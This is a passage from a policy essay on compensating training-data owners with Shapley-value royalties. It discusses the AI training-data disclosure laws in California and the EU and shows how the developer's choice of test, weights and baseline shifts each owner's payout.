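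Current disclosure laws provide very little of this. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. According to PlainStamp's *California AB 2013*, the summary must cover 12 categories of information, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material and, in general ranges, how many data points they have. The law doesn't prescribe a format (Jones Day, 2025), and its text sets no specific penalty for noncompliance (Mondaq).

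OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents by the deadline, while xAI sued to block the law. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures lack details about particular datasets.

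The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's summary names no licensors and gives no amounts by category. A newspaper publisher could learn from such documents that a developer uses web pages and licensed data, but it couldn't work out its own share of the tokens, let alone how much those tokens added to the model.

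Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a post on Techdirt, calls this practically impossible, partly because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. But Shapley values for whole sources don't require such a list. A list of websites, datasets and licensors with their token counts would be enough to define the players, and developers presumably keep something like it for their own use.

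### Who chooses the utility

Even a perfect audit would only confirm that the developer had applied the chosen utility correctly. In experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues, EuroParl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, had a negative value when the output was an English medical abstract, so its owner would have received nothing. When the output was a speech in Swedish, EuroParl had a high value and every other source was close to zero. Both results are reasonable, but the owner's income would depend on how many Swedish speeches the test included.

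Smaller changes also affect payments. Suppose the 20 points that a model scores when trained only on the scientific papers all come from science questions, and the developer counts those points twice. With the same training data and model, the papers' share of the $70 million rises from $26.7 million to $36.3 million, and each news archive loses $4.8 million.

If the pool is fixed, the developer may not care how the owners divide it, unless it or a business partner owns one of the sources. If the developer pays per point, it gains from any choice that makes the total smaller. The easiest way to do this is to change the baseline. If the developer treats archive B as free because it has already scraped a copy from the web, archive A adds nothing to the baseline, and only the scientific papers earn anything. The developer then owes $30 million instead of $70 million. Meta's pirated library similarly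 reduced what it was willing to pay for books.

The Shapley royalty share uses the outputs that customers pay for, which leaves the developer less room to choose a convenient test. The developer still chooses the baseline and whether to measure value in bits, a measure that may have little to do with what customers would pay. A contract could fix the baseline, the test and the weights before anyone calculates a score. Owners would argue for tests that suit their own data, but they wouldn't yet know exactly how much money each choice would bring them.
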